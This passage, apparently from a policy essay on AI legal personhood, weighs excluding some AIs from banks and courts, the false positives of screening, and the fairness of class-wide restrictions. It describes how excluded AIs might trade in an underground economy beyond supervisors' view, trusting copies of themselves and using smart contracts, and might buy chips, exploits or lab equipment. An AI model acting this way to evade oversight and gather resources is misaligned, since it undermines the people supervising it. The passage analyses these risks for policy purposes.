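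Salib and Goldstein quote an older example from the historian Pieter Emmer. The Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants and seized their assets, and foreigners who had lent them money couldn't get it back. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, including those the Inquisition had left alone.

Screening would also flag some lawful AIs by mistake. Suppose a bank has 100,000 AI customers, of whom 100 are excluded AIs in disguise. Its software catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 99,900 customers, or 4,995 lawful AIs. About 98% of the flagged accounts would belong to lawful AIs. A bank with enough staff could investigate each account, but a bank short of time might close them all.

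The AIs most at risk would be those with short records, those with small accounts, and those that share a base model with an excluded AI. Humans would suffer too. A translator who works for an AI might lose her bank account when her employer loses its own, and a company with several AI shareholders might lose suppliers that didn't want to work out whether the 50 percent rule applied. The firms most willing to serve such customers would be those with the least to lose, which are also the firms most likely to serve excluded AIs.

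Without a registry that banks could safely rely on, over-compliance could turn a narrow exclusion into a broad one.

### Trading without courts

An excluded AI could still trade with people who were willing to break the law or had never agreed to obey it. Filan suggested reputation might be enough to keep such trade honest, as it is for most small purchases. Salib accepted that trade can exist without law, citing Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, but said it usually stays small. It works in close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. An AI that can't sue has little recourse if a stranger takes its $40 million for chips and never delivers them.

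The best reply to the worry that exclusion would drive AIs underground is that an outlaw AI would be poorer than a lawful one and would struggle to make the large purchases that matter most for training a successor. But an underground economy of AIs might grow larger than the human one. Copies of the same model could predict each other's behaviour unusually well, so they might trust each other without courts. Smart contracts could also hold a buyer's money until a digital product arrived.

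The underground economy would also be much harder to supervise. Suppose AIs earn and spend $10 billion a year in the open, and supervisors miss 2% of the spending, or $200 million. If a ban drove the same AIs underground and cut their income to $500 million, but supervisors missed 80% of the spending, the missed amount would double to $400 million. At these rates, the ban would reduce unsupervised spending only if it cut the AIs' income below $250 million a year, which is less than North Korea's remote programmers earn under false names.

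Unwatched money is dangerous, but AIs that later stopped obeying could also misuse the $9.8 billion that supervisors can see. Which economy is safer depends on what people fear. Keeping AIs poor protects people from an AI that needs tens of thousands of chips, but even a poor AI could afford one exploit or a small amount of laboratory equipment, so supervision is the better protection against an AI that needs only those.

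### Is it fair to exclude AIs for what they are?

A ban on all AI persons would restrict many that had harmed nobody. Governments have often barred whole groups from certain trades or from owning land, usually by claiming that the group was dangerous. Most people now regard those laws as unjust, even where some members of the group had committed crimes. If an AI has interests of its own, excluding it because of what other AIs might do seems wrong in the same way.

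Nobody knows whether AIs have such interests. Salib and Goldstein point out that philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing and that scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. They warn that denying basic protections to AIs that can suffer would be a moral catastrophe. Their proposal avoids the question by justifying AI rights on the grounds of human safety, but this makes the rights easier to remove. They argue that if people grant AIs rights for safety, overriding those rights for the same reason has "lower moral stakes" than overriding the rights of humans.

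That argument works only if AIs don't matter morally in themselves. If they do, they have a claim to fair treatment whether or not treating them fairly is useful.

Leibo and colleagues hold that the community decides what people owe an AI, and that no fact about the AI's nature could settle the question. This view is little help in judging whether a restriction is fair, because communities have also chosen to deny rights to humans. Critics of those choices usually want to say that they were wrong at the time, even though the community had made them.

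Safety can still justify some restrictions on a whole class. The law doesn't let children buy guns, although most children would never shoot anybody, and most US states let children cancel contracts they have signed. People accept these rules partly because they are limited and every child grows out of them. Quarantine is a closer comparison. It confines people who might be dangerous even though they have done nothing wrong, but it ends when a test shows they aren't dangerous, and the authorities have to feed them in the meantime.

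By that standard, a weapons ban on all AI persons is easy to defend. It takes away little that an AI needs, and a mistake about which AI to trust with a missile could kill many people. A cap on compute is fair if AIs can earn a higher one by passing tests or behaving well. Fully blocking every AI person would be like a quarantine without food, because it would also stop companies from running the AIs.
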